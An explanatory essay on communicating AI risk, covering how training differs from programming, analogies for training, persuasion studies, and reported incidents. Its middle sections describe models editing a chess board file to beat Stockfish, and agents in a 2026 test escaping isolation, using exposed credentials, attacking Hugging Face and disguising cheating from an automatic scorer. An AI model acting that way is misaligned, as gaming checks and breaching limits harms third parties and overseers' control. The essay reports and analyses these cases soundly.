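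A written specification also gives less control over the chatbot than over the dose program. The pharmacy can require that the dose program never exceed a certain amount, and the programmer can add a line that enforces the limit every time. The chatbot's developer can write "never encourage anyone to exceed the stated dose" and train the model to follow that rule, but nobody knows how to guarantee that it will. A conventional filter that blocks suspicious answers will catch only the wordings its author thought of. Developers also don't have a complete list of what a model can do. Users have found abilities in released chatbots that the companies hadn't noticed, such as working out where a photograph was taken.

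This contrast is easy to exaggerate. Old bugs come back in ordinary software, and nobody can promise that a program of several million lines has no bugs. Trained models have also become more reliable at many things. But the programmer who corrected the line about kilograms knows why the fault happened and why it should not happen again, while the developer who retrained the chatbot has only test results to go on.

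Making Science Public (2026) compares this situation with biology, where people also talk about instructions and codes. Biologists who describe DNA as instructions can trace the chain of causes from a gene to a protein to what the protein does. AI systems now find security flaws in real programs, but even their builders can't trace how, and the field has no precise vocabulary for it yet. So people explaining AI have to use metaphors they can't check against a known mechanism.

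### Whether newcomers think of bugs at all

In a forum discussion of this contrast, a reader who knew only a little Python doubted that most people have such a detailed picture of ordinary software. The reader agreed that people know bugs can do serious damage, and perhaps that bugs are mistakes in code, but said that most of their acquaintances otherwise had almost no idea how computing works. The reader most often encountered a vague but very strong feeling that humans will always control the planet and that nothing more intelligent than us can exist.

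The Searchlight survey partly supports this reader. Mishra found that older people were especially likely to think programmers had written rules for how a chatbot should write. But the many respondents who pictured a database would blame a bad answer on a wrong entry, not on a bug. Only 51 per cent knew that chatbots can make things up. When asked what it means for an AI to "hallucinate", 21 per cent thought it meant the AI was creating images in its mind.

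The comparison with bugs is probably most useful for managers, engineers and other people who work with software. An explainer would first have to teach other listeners how conventional software fails and then tell them that AI is different, so it would be quicker to start with how training works. Some may feel they don't need the lesson, since Rutgers found that the share of Americans who say they understand the basics of AI grew by nine percentage points between late 2024 and the summer of 2026.

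### Where "told" stops being the right word

A language model starts as a large set of random numbers. The developers collect text, and a training program repeatedly shows the model the beginning of a passage and has it assign a probability to every word that might come next. The program then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make the word that actually came next more likely. IT Brief New Zealand writes that the model learns "not through explicit instruction" but by gradually improving its predictions.

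A toy model with one number, *w*, shows where the final values come from. It only has to complete the phrase "the nurse took the patient's" with either "temperature" or "pulse". It gives "temperature" the probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*w*</sup>)

and starts with *w* = 0, so *p* is 0.5. Whenever the text says "temperature", the training program raises *w* by 0.1 × (1 − *p*). Whenever it says "pulse", the program lowers *w* by 0.1 × *p*. The first "temperature" moves *w* to 0.05 and *p* to about 0.51. If nine out of ten of the nurses in the text take temperatures, the rises and falls balance when *p* is 0.9, and *w* ends up hovering around 2.2.

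Nobody typed in the value 2.2. The engineers wrote the rule for adjusting *w* and chose the text. The text came from people writing about nurses, not instructing a computer. With different text, the same rule would have produced a different number. In a real model, each of the billions of numbers affects predictions about many different words.

The developers then turn this predictor into an assistant. They train it on sample conversations and have people rate its answers. The training program adjusts the numbers to make highly rated answers more likely. The developers also give it problems that a computer can check, such as programming exercises, and strengthen whatever led to a correct answer.

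People choose the problems and the reward at this stage, but they may not get what they hoped for. Suppose the reward for an exercise depends on ten tests. A model that writes a working program passes all ten, and so does a model that finds the expected answers and writes a program that just prints them. Both earn the full reward, so training strengthens both approaches. The second approach is an example of what researchers call **specification gaming**, meeting the stated or rewarded objective in a way its designers did not want. When it happens with a training reward, they also call it **reward hacking**.

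A computer still does only what it is told when it carries out the multiplication, because it follows each step of the code exactly. A user can also reasonably be said to "tell" a finished chatbot to write a letter, much as one would tell a colleague. But how the chatbot responds to that request, including how closely it follows it, depends on what its training produced. The programmer told the dose program to use kilograms, but nobody gave the chatbot a comparable instruction about how to treat requests.

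Knowing exactly what the training program rewards isn't enough to know what the model can do, either. Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch words together by probability, without reference to meaning. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* accepts that this describes the aim of the first stage of training, but points out that most people who have used ChatGPT can see that it does much more than parrot its training text.

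### Growing, breeding, raising and training

Since "programmed" is misleading, explainers have looked for another everyday word. Soares says that AI systems are grown. Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, has used a version of this metaphor to explain why nobody fully understands how language models work. He has mixed feelings about it and warns against applying it uncritically, since people do know a good deal about the models, including what they are trained to do.

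Comparing training to gardening is a quick way to explain that nobody wrote the model's behaviour, because a gardener chooses the soil and the water but doesn't place each leaf. But a tomato seed already contains the plan for a tomato, while a language model's starting numbers are random. The metaphor may also make AI sound like a natural process that would happen anyway, although companies decide to train these systems, pay enormous sums to do it and could decide to stop.

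The breeding analogy puts more responsibility on people. A dog breeder picks the parents but doesn't design the puppies' genes, and may get traits he didn't want. Breeders who wanted pugs with flat faces also got pugs that struggle to breathe. This example is a good way to introduce the finding that training a model to write insecure code also changed its answers on quite different subjects. The analogy is weaker on speed and scale. A breeder waits years for a few litters and lives with the dogs, while a developer can adjust a model many thousands of times in a few weeks and then run thousands of identical copies. Breeding also starts with an animal that already wants food, company and safety, so listeners may assume that an AI has these desires from the start.

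Comparing training to raising a child shows that we can't simply install values. Children learn from what their parents do as well as from what they say, and sometimes learn the wrong lesson. But the comparison is also too reassuring. Most children of reasonably kind parents turn out reasonably decent, partly because humans, as a social species, are born with a capacity for affection and shame. A listener who hears "we are raising AI" may think that good parenting will be enough.

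Models and people also learn differently. In *The Metaphor is the Message*, Brake objects to comparing the two in an argument about copyright, where people defend training on books by saying that humans learn from books too. He thinks the similarity probably ends once the material has been gathered, because the model turns it into a set of weights, while a person combines it with the experience of living in a body. In some respects a developer has more power than a parent, because the developer can save a copy of the model before trying a lesson and go back to that copy if the lesson goes badly.

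Training a pet is the analogy closest to the reward stage. An owner who scolds the dog for lying on the sofa may teach it to stay off only when someone is in the room. The scolding fits both that lesson and the one the owner intended, and the owner finds out which one the dog learned only by coming home early. This quickly shows why good behaviour during training doesn't prove that a system has learned what its trainers meant. But a dog works for biscuits because it already likes them, whereas a model doesn't start out wanting its reward, which is a score that the training program uses to adjust the model's numbers. Dogs also don't get cleverer than their owners, so a listener may picture a naughty pet and feel no alarm.

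### Models that cheated at chess

An explainer can avoid some of these difficulties by describing what trained models have done. In early 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, had seven language models play chess against Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any of them. The models could write out their reasoning in a scratchpad. They entered their moves through a computer's command line, so unlike AlphaGo, which could only choose among legal moves, they could also look at and change files on the computer.

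According to TIME, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of its chess games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 per cent, without any hint from the researchers. In one game that o1-preview was losing, it wrote that the task was to win against a powerful engine and "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that recorded where the pieces stood, giving itself a winning position, and the engine resigned. Fortune (2025) adds that some models used Stockfish itself to choose their moves. Only o1-preview's attempts succeeded, in 6 per cent of its games.

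GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only when the researchers prompted them to, and two newer OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, did not try. Greater ability alone therefore did not explain the cheating. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had tightened its safeguards, but they couldn't tell whether it had blocked this particular trick or reduced such behaviour generally. They also left out some early tests in which o1-preview cheated more often, because its rate later fell. Jeffrey Ladish, the executive director of Palisade, said the figures were approximate because companies can change a model without telling anyone.

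In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, Alfaro objects that TIME's story implied the models had a basic form of consciousness. The story doesn't mention consciousness, and a model doesn't need it to edit a file. But explainers should expect this sort of misunderstanding, because people tend to hear "cheated" as a claim about character.

Better reasons for caution are that the researchers had given the models a task they could hardly complete honestly, and that "win" is a rather open instruction. A person given that instruction and full access to the computer might wonder whether it was a puzzle about computers. The experiment would be more worrying if the models had cheated just as often after being told to use only legal moves. As it stands, it resembles a genie granting a wish exactly as worded, except that o1-preview had noticed the difference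 between winning and winning fairly, as its note shows.

Ladish thinks the cause is rewarding models for solving hard problems, which he says trains them "to be relentless". TIME then imagined an AI assistant that finds a restaurant full and exploits the booking system to displace other diners. The report of the agent that did much the same with a full gym class came eighteen months later.

### The attack on Hugging Face

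The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a much larger case. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit known security flaws, when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later invited staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

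OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages in a shared internal system and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a prototype not intended for release. Most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

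Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had reported that they broke in to steal the solutions. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct final answer for any task. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for getting the answer improperly, so they set out to learn how to fool it. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so they could have passed by handing in their answers.

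The investigators had AI systems classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
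| Helping other agents | 21 |

The early accounts were partly right, since most of these agents were also interested in solutions. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and they took the agents' reasons from what the agents wrote while working, which may not fully reflect what drove them. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, did most of the reading, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though the investigators say they stand by its conclusions.

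The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task and unethical. At least one refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents worked hard to disguise their cheating but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. They were trying to get past an automatic scorer.

### Bad goals, bad instructions or bad locks

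OpenAI told these agents to hack, but it told each one to use one particular flaw in one particular program and warned that it would fail if it did anything else. The agents discussed this restriction at length and worked hard to get around it, so a newcomer who believes that computers only do what they are told cannot fully explain their behavior by saying that OpenAI told them to hack. A clearer prompt might have stopped o1-preview from cheating at chess, but it is hard to see what one would have added here. The explanation closest to the newcomer's is that agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the models' training had included cooperating with other agents in some situations.

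Security was weak. The agents found shared systems that let them communicate, a route to the open internet and working passwords left exposed. With better barriers, they might have spent the week cheating on a test without harming anyone outside OpenAI. But like an unlocked door in a burglary, the weak barriers explain how the agents could get out, not why they tried.

The weeks before the attack show the difference between fixing a bug and changing what a model tends to do. In late June, agents had gained administrator access to the same shared system and were leaving each other messages there. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed the hole that had given them that access and wiped the system, including the messages. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were leaving messages again. The repair had fixed the software, but the agents still had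 impossible tasks and still looked for help with them.

OpenAI had assigned the agents to exploit a specified flaw, but many pursued a passing score by any available means. In that sense they had a wrong goal, one that training on automatically marked problems could plausibly produce. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), written before the investigation, was therefore not quite right to present the incident as an example of how aggressively agents may pursue the objectives people assign them.

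It is harder to say that the agents had a wrong final goal, as the stamp collector does. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer, which a system that cared only about its own score would not do. A loose set of learned habits, such as persisting, finding a way to pass and helping peers, would explain this at least as well as any single aim. There is also no evidence that the agents wanted anything from Hugging Face beyond the test. The incident is good evidence that capable systems can knowingly override clear instructions, but weaker evidence for the kind of lasting, arbitrary goal in the paperclip story.

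The investigators had no mandate to study how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR has called for companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the serious ones, including the "motives" behind them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates earlier incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and another for how much it did to hide this. Keeping the two apart also helps explainers, because listeners often assume that an AI that breaks out must also be plotting against people. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get, but stressed that this was a personal opinion.

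OpenAI could close the security holes as it would any others, but the model responsible for most of the attack had no faulty line of code to correct. OpenAI deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. This should keep the model from attacking anyone else, but while the restriction lasts, OpenAI's researchers can't run the experiments that might show what goal the model was pursuing.

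## What happens when explanations are tested

Harket's father came away from their conversation agreeing that AI could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but he didn't understand how it could do harm that nobody intended. A pollster who asked him before and after how risky AI was might have recorded some progress. Asking him to explain how unintended harm could happen would have revealed the misunderstanding.

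People understand an argument if they can say what it claims and apply it to a case nobody has mentioned. They find it convincing if it makes them think the conclusion is more likely. They act on it if, for example, they sign a petition or change how they vote. These don't always go together. Müller and Cannon understand the argument for AI risk well and reject it, while many people sign petitions about things they couldn't explain. Researchers who test messages about AI risk tend to measure belief, or what people say they would do. Psychologists who study learning have looked more closely at whether an analogy helps people understand.

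### What a listener carries over

In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) argues that people who hear an analogy carry over relations, which connect two or more things, and drop attributes, which describe only one. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system matches the nucleus to the sun and an electron to a planet. They conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

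Listeners don't keep every relation either. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Gentner's explanation is that mass, distance and attraction form a connected system that explains why the planets go round the sun rather than the reverse, whereas the sun's heat has nothing to do with the orbits. Her "systematicity principle" holds that people are more likely to carry over a relation that belongs to such a system than one that stands alone.

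If she is right, an explainer can guess which flaws in a story will mislead listeners. Physical details, such as the fur on the monkey's paw, won't affect what they expect of an AI. But the holy man's purpose explains everything else in that story, so listeners are likely to carry it over to the AI. In the anthill story, the harm comes from a plan that doesn't consider the ants, which is the idea the explainer wants listeners to apply to AI.

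### The general and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak tested whether people could use an analogy to solve a problem. They asked students to imagine a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, and a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

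Some students had first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all of them have mines that a large force would set off. He divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive at the same time. Other students read a story in which the general used much the same method on a problem less like the doctor's. The researchers told both groups to try using the story they had read.

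| What the students had read | Share who thought of converging rays |
|---|---:|
| No story | 8% |
| The general's method, with a less similar problem | 49% |
| The fortress story | 76% |

In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a test of recall, and then tried the doctor's problem. When the instructions mentioned that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 of 12 solved it. Without that sentence, far fewer did. Summarising this and later work by the same researchers, Pedone (2001) reports that about 10 per cent of people solve the problem with no story, about 30 per cent solve it unprompted after reading the story, and roughly another 50 per cent solve it once someone tells them to use the story. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 study in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint significantly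 improved solutions.

Many people therefore had the answer in memory but didn't notice that it applied. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), people make such connections unprompted much less often when the two cases come from different fields and look nothing alike. Gentner (*Analogy*, 2025) also reports that people tend to be reminded of cases with similar surface features rather than the same underlying relations, though she adds that researchers later disputed these generalisations.

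Genies and AI systems look about as different as armies and rays. An explainer who says that an AI is like a genie has already given the hint, so the listener doesn't need to notice the connection. The listener has a harder task a month later, when they read about a company's new AI agent and nobody mentions genies. If these findings apply, many people who understood the explanation won't think of the genie then.

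Students who read the fortress story also came up with fewer ideas of other kinds, an average of 1.17 each compared with 2.12 among those who read no story. Of the students without a story, 28 per cent suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with only 2 per cent of those who had read about the fortress. One student in an earlier experiment liked his first solution so much that he found it hard to think of others. A listener who has just heard about King Midas may likewise think only of giving better-worded orders.

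A misleading comparison may also encourage mistakes. In another experiment, students first had to solve the general's problem themselves. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down the same road, 10 then suggested spreading the doctor's rays out over time. Only 3 of the other 21 did. Spreading the rays out wouldn't work, because they would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. The students could write down ideas they later rejected, so Gick and Holyoak claim only that a false analogy might have misled them.

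### Starting from what the listener already believes

When students reject an analogy, physics teachers can use bridging analogies, which are cases that fall between the two being compared. Many students don't believe that a table pushes up on a book lying on it, though they accept that a spring pushes back against a hand. If the teacher says the table is like the spring, they may object that tables aren't springy. The teacher then adds cases such as a book on soft foam, followed by a book on a thin board that visibly bends, so that students have to accept only a small change at each step.

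An explainer could build a similar series for AI. It might start with the dog that stays off the sofa only when its owner is in the room, then move to the model that passes its programming tests by printing the expected answers, which shows that the pattern doesn't require an animal's appetites. The agent that cancelled other people's gym reservations would then show a system getting a result in the outside world by means its user might well have forbidden. The last step, to a system that can outplan everyone, is much larger. The explainer can't demonstrate it because no such machine exists yet, whereas the physics teacher can finish by bouncing a beam of light off a mirror on the table to show that the table bends.

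Teachers can also use a refutation text, which states the mistaken belief, says that it is wrong and explains what is true instead. One might read, "Many people think that a chatbot can only do what a programmer has told it to do. In fact, no programmer wrote its answers. They come from numbers that a training program adjusted automatically." An ordinary text would explain the training and leave readers to notice that it conflicts with what they believed. Studies in science education have generally found that refutation texts are better at changing readers' minds.

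A refutation text, which states a misconception and then corrects it, suits the belief that a computer does only what it is told, because listeners may hold that belief without ever mentioning it. Writers still have to be careful about what they call a mistake, since the belief is close to true of the bank's computer that pays the rent. Researchers know how chatbots get their behaviour, so a text can correct the belief about them. But philosophers still disagree about whether a perfectly rational mind would be moral, and a text that called this idea a misconception would be claiming more than anyone has shown.

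### One argument each

The doctor's problem has a right answer, so researchers can tell whether the story helped. A good result is harder to define when someone reads an argument that AI might end humanity. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes four small polls of about 570 Americans in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. The main poll included 500 of them. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it largely powerless. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

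In the main poll, 20 per cent of people (about 100) raised their estimate, 15 per cent (about 75) lowered it and the rest kept it the same. If people had been equally likely to move either way, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in fifteen. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3 per cent.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. The researchers introduced it like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it came third from bottom at raising their estimates. Their ratings therefore hid some difference in how they responded to it and to the better arguments. People may call an argument compelling because it is clear, because they agree with it, or to be polite, so an explainer probably shouldn't read much into hearing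 "that's a good point."

Estimates weren't very reliable either. People gave much lower figures when they chose from buttons showing ranges than when they used a slider or typed a number. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero.

The most striking result came from listing counterarguments under each argument, after which 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The groups were small and tested in separate rounds, but a plausible explanation is that participants read the objections last, with no reply to them. One reader of the results proposed adding a response after each objection, which would make the page more like a refutation text, but admitted that this might just reverse the result again.

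Explainers can probably persuade more people by leaving out objections, but those people will understand the argument less well and will hear the objections later from someone else.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes going out of control: people using AI to bring about a future that others would find catastrophic, AI speeding up the invention of dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for anyone to manage. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent, including the one about capable systems with the wrong goals, raised estimates less. The argument that developers don't understand how trained models work was among those that raised them least. If readers were divided evenly among the arguments, only about 45 people read each one, and a few different answers could have changed the order.

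An appeal to expert opinion did worst. It gave 5 per cent as an example of the chance that experts assign to extinction, but participants had started at an average of 24 per cent, and half had started above 11 per cent. The same reader suggested that many had therefore lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure.

Of the eleven arguments, the closest to an analogy was what AI Impacts calls the second species argument. Humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, the argument goes, so an AI with abilities superior to ours would dominate us. One listed objection is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't obviously come to dominate them. Because this argument differed from the other ten in subject and logic as well as in its use of animals, we can't tell from the poll what the comparison itself contributed. The researchers asked people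 whether they understood the argument they had read but didn't test their understanding.

### An hour at Harvard

Testing a paragraph on a screen reveals little about what an explainer can do with more time. In March 2026 Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a public event at Harvard. He gave a 13-minute talk, spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that nobody outside the companies did much to slow its development.

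Of the participants, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range. The median range rose from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent. People who had heard less about the subject beforehand were more likely to raise their estimates.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
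| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The first row, which matters most for newcomers, describes nine people out of fifteen. Only one of the 89 had heard nothing before. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so people who think the idea is absurd were presumably absent. Half of the audience already put the risk at 40 per cent or more, whereas the median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 per cent.

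The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and the speaker co-wrote it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt some pressure to report higher estimates, even anonymously, after listening to someone argue for them. The survey also asked about earlier exposure only after the event, when people who had just discovered how much there was to know might have rated their exposure lower than they would have an hour before.

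Kestin raised objections during the conversation, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Estimates still rose, unlike in the AI Impacts rounds with counterarguments. The reason may be that Soares was there to answer the objections, but the two audiences differed in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

People also became more confident in their estimates, especially those with little earlier exposure, whose confidence rose by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really changed their minds. It may be, but people can also become more confident in a misunderstanding. Attendees weren't asked to explain why an AI might have goals nobody wanted. The study also measured the effect of the whole evening, so it can't show whether any particular analogy helped.

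### From belief to action

At Harvard, 93 per cent of the matched participants already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many campaigners care more about whether people will act to reduce that risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. They wrote three for each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Most of the team work at the Seismic Foundation or other public communication and policy organisations.

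Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They did this 15 times with different sets. This method stops people from giving every message a high score, but it produces only relative results, so a message can come last either because it has no effect or because the others are better.

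Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and only fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, have trouble imagining exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers outside their own experience. They acknowledge that they haven't tested any of these explanations for AI. The explanations can't fully account for the result, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did somewhat better than those about existential risk, although they also concern mass death and something few people have experienced.

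The study measured which messages people said would move them, but didn't test whether they acted. Its focus groups suggest that this difference matters. Participants cared a lot about losing their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Job loss, the best-performing theme, might therefore lead to less political action than its score implies.

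Someone may follow the argument about wrong goals and still choose the message about children because they have children, so an explainer shouldn't conclude from that choice that people can't understand or accept the argument. Trippenbach and colleagues compared themes and persuasive tactics, such as stressing risk, citing consensus or telling a story, but not the same message with and without an analogy.

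Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes research that came closer to comparing two explanations. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Engagious, a research company, ran separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. In the first round, participants heard a script arguing that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

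In the second round, the company replaced the warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizeable persuasive effect, and says that risks people had dismissed as scaremongering now seemed plausible. This fits the AI Impacts poll, where the appeal to expert opinion also did badly.

But Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores, and it changed other parts of the script too. It added an admission that the risk sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI was making people dumber with a complaint that AI was "dehumanizing". The incident may therefore not account for all of the improvement.

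The second script prompted participants to bring up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a film in which machines turn on people. Engagious thinks the mention of science fiction may have given them a familiar reference point. The response would also make sense if people recall stories with similar surface features, since those films have dangerous machines and the King Midas story doesn't. Someone who connects the attack with *Terminator* may become more worried but still think that the machines hated us. Engagious' summary of the incident includes "engaging in deception", though the investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to get past an automatic scorer.

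Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner for those policies may therefore not need to explain the orthogonality thesis.

### Comparing one explanation with another

Noah Wilson, who organises public education about AI risk, ran a pilot study in which he assigned 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, to read one of four short texts. Two of the texts used analogies. One explained that AI systems take goals literally, using the examples of the genie, King Midas and a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. The other asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell an honest candidate from a flatterer or a schemer,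 just as developers may not be able to tell why a model behaves well in training. Of the remaining two texts, one described experts' concerns and the other was a story about people gradually handing over control to AI.

Readers then said how much the text had changed their concern about catastrophic risks. The story of gradual loss of control had the highest average, 1.88 points, and the text with the genie had the lowest, 1.24. The differences weren't statistically significant, but with only about 25 people per text, this doesn't show that the texts work equally well. Detecting differences of the size Wilson observed would usually take about 200 people in total.

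Overall, 79 per cent of readers reported becoming more concerned. Wilson takes this as confirmation that a three-minute text can shift opinion. But he only asked people afterwards how much their views had changed, and no group read an irrelevant text as a control, which would have been worth including after the decoy about music. The texts also differed in both content and form, so even if the one about the eight-year-old heir had clearly done best, that wouldn't have shown that the analogy was responsible.

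A better test would give two groups the same explanation of how an AI could end up with a goal nobody chose, except that one group would get an analogy where the other got a direct statement of the same length. Researchers could then describe a new case and ask whether more careful instructions would have prevented the harm, whether a cleverer system would have behaved better, and whether the system must have disliked anyone. These answers can be marked right or wrong, unlike an estimate of the probability of extinction, and the wrong ones would show which mistakes each analogy encourages. Asking again a month later, without mentioning the analogy, would show whether people still thought of it.

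A comparison can quickly change how people picture AI, as the companion video in Chen and colleagues' experiment did, but that doesn't show that a comparison would help anyone follow the argument for risk.

### Analogies or plain argument

Without that kind of evidence, people who explain AI risk rely on experience. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends speaking without jargon, pointing to real incidents and finding out what the other person already worries about. It reduces the case to two claims: many experts think we will soon create AIs far smarter and more powerful than people, and there is a good chance that we won't be able to control them.

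An advantage of plain argument is that a listener who doubts the second claim has to say why people would be able to control such a system, and can't dismiss the claim by objecting that genies aren't real. But the two claims are short because they leave out what newcomers find hard. Someone who believes that a computer does only what it is told will immediately reject the second claim, and the explainer will then need a way to show how a trained model is different.

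The same advice compares releasing untested AI to driving a car without brakes or flying in an untested plane. These comparisons are so familiar that they hardly seem like analogies, but they can mislead too. Car makers know how to fit brakes, but Soares' attempts to give the enchanted broom a stop button suggest that doing the equivalent for a very capable AI may be much harder.

In a forum argument about comparing AI with biological weapons, one participant thought that experts could make such comparisons carefully, but that people addressing the public should stop because the comparisons imply things that aren't true. Another replied that nobody can explain anything without analogies, since even saying that AI runs on computer chips will make listeners think of other things that run on chips, which will help them in some ways and mislead them in others. The second participant offered to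 find misleading comparisons in any introduction the first one approved of.

The reply seems right about newcomers. Someone who hears the word "computer" already has a picture of one, often of a machine that looks things up or follows a script, and plain language won't remove it. Even if every analogy misleads somewhere, though, explainers still have to ask where, and how much it matters. The first participant later accepted specific comparisons, such as that countries may pursue both technologies for their power without appreciating what happens if they lose control of them, but still rejected the general claim that AI needs regulating like a pathogen. In Gentner's terms, the specific comparisons specify which relation the listener should carry over. They also give the listener the hint that helped Gick and Holyoak's students so much.

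Real incidents don't settle the dispute either, because they also serve as comparisons. An explainer who describes the attack on Hugging Face is asking the listener to infer something about future systems from how agents behaved in July 2026. Those agents are a closer comparison than a genie, since they and future systems are both trained models acting through computers, and Gentner would probably place the comparison nearer to what she calls literal similarity. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and people stopped them, so a listener could reasonably conclude that better security at companies will solve the problem.

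Even people who agree on an analogy disagree about how to word it. One version of the second species argument asked whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. One writer thought this sounded unnatural and suggested asking whether chimpanzees are better off because humans exist. One reader preferred the original because it directly mentions inventing something more powerful than yourself. Another thought both versions missed the point, since apes didn't invent humans. A drama teacher estimated that only about 10 of the 100 people they dealt with regularly would understand the writer's revised examples, given twenty seconds of attention.

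The writer admitted to not having tested the wording rigorously, but had shown their partner a campaign poster designed by a friend. The poster was meant to explain the difference between narrow AI, which does a single task such as playing chess, and AGI. The partner said it made AGI look like an AI that makes chess programs. Asking how worried the poster made them would not have revealed this misunderstanding. In conversation, an explainer can check for misunderstandings by asking the listener to describe the danger in their own words. Harket only learned that his explanation had failed because his father told him what he had taken from it.
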